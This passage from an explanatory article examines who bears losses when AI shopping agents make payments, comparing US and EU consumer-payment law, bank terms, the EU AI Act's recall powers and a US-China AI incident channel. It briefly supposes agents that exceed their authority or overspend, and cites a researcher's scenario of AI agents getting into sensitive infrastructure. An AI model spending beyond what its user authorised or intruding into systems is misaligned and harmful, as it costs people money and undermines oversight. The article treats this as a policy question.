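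Tech Times considers the matter open because the rules assume that a human started the payment. Maya could argue that the exception doesn't apply because an AI agent isn't a legal person. But the company that runs the agent is a legal person, and she gave it her login. Mondaq's reading therefore seems more likely to prevail in ordinary cases. That reading leaves her with a claim against the agent's provider, and Mondaq regards the law on such claims as unsettled.

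The banks' new terms are further evidence of this. Wells Fargo's agreement, in force from 24 November, treats every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised. JPMorgan's will do much the same from January 2027. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids terms that waive the rights it gives consumers, so these terms matter most where the act gives consumers no rights.

If a criminal stole Maya's card details, she would be in a much better position. By law she would typically owe at most \$50 on a credit card, or \$500 on a debit card if she reported the theft in time, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. The bank can often pass the loss to the seller if the seller can't prove the customer authorised the payment. So an honest shop that sells to agents has its own reason to demand signed instructions.

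Stablecoins offer less protection because, as Tech Times notes, card networks' refund procedures don't cover them. If Maya's agent had paid through x402, she would have to recover the money from the shop or the agent's provider.

Maya's cousin Paul, who lives in Lyon, has somewhat different rights. Under the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. A record that somebody used Paul's card details doesn't by itself prove that he consented. If he didn't, the bank must normally refund him by the end of the next business day. But he may have to bear the loss if he was grossly negligent with his login details, and a bank might argue that a customer who gave them to an agent was.

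The directive also makes it harder to delegate a purchase completely. For most online payments, Paul has to confirm his identity in two independent ways, and his confirmation applies to a specific amount and payee. An agent that finds a bargain while he is asleep can't easily provide that confirmation. A seller can instead charge him under an agreement he confirmed in advance. If the agreement named no exact amount and the charge was more than he could reasonably have expected, he has eight weeks to ask his bank for a refund. This refund rule works fairly well for cases where an agent overspends, but it applies only when the seller starts the payment.

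For most goods bought online, EU law also gives Paul 14 days to cancel without giving a reason. He can return a telescope even if nobody can prove that his agent made a mistake. But he has to claim the refund from the seller, and a shop on another continent may not reply.

The US government hasn't said who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority. When a senator asked a Treasury nominee about this in November, she cited "a lot of unanswered questions" and took no position, FedScoop reported.

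### How far can governments reach?

The EU has much stronger powers over the companies that develop models. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test its model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

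These powers might matter if thousands of shopping agents shared a dangerous fault in one model. But they won't get Paul a refund, because the act regulates the model, not the sale. They also work better on a model that the developer runs itself. If the Commission recalls an open-weight model, the developer can stop offering it, but the copy on the telescope shop's computer will still work. The Commission would then need help from authorities where the shop is.

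Such help depends on agreements between governments. In the most prominent recent one, made in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical. Neither passage requires a government to investigate an agent or shut it down when the other asks.

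The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. But the investor Stephen Wu points out that the channel's usefulness depends largely on whether the two sides define an "incident" and on who answers at each end. A stolen model, a break-in by agents and a market crash might all qualify, and each would need different officials.

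President Trump and President Xi were due to discuss the subject further at a summit on 18 and 19 November. Before they met, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called anything like an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. A treaty on everyday trade between agents might be easier, since neither country gains much from letting its shops cheat foreign customers, but the September agreement doesn't mention one.
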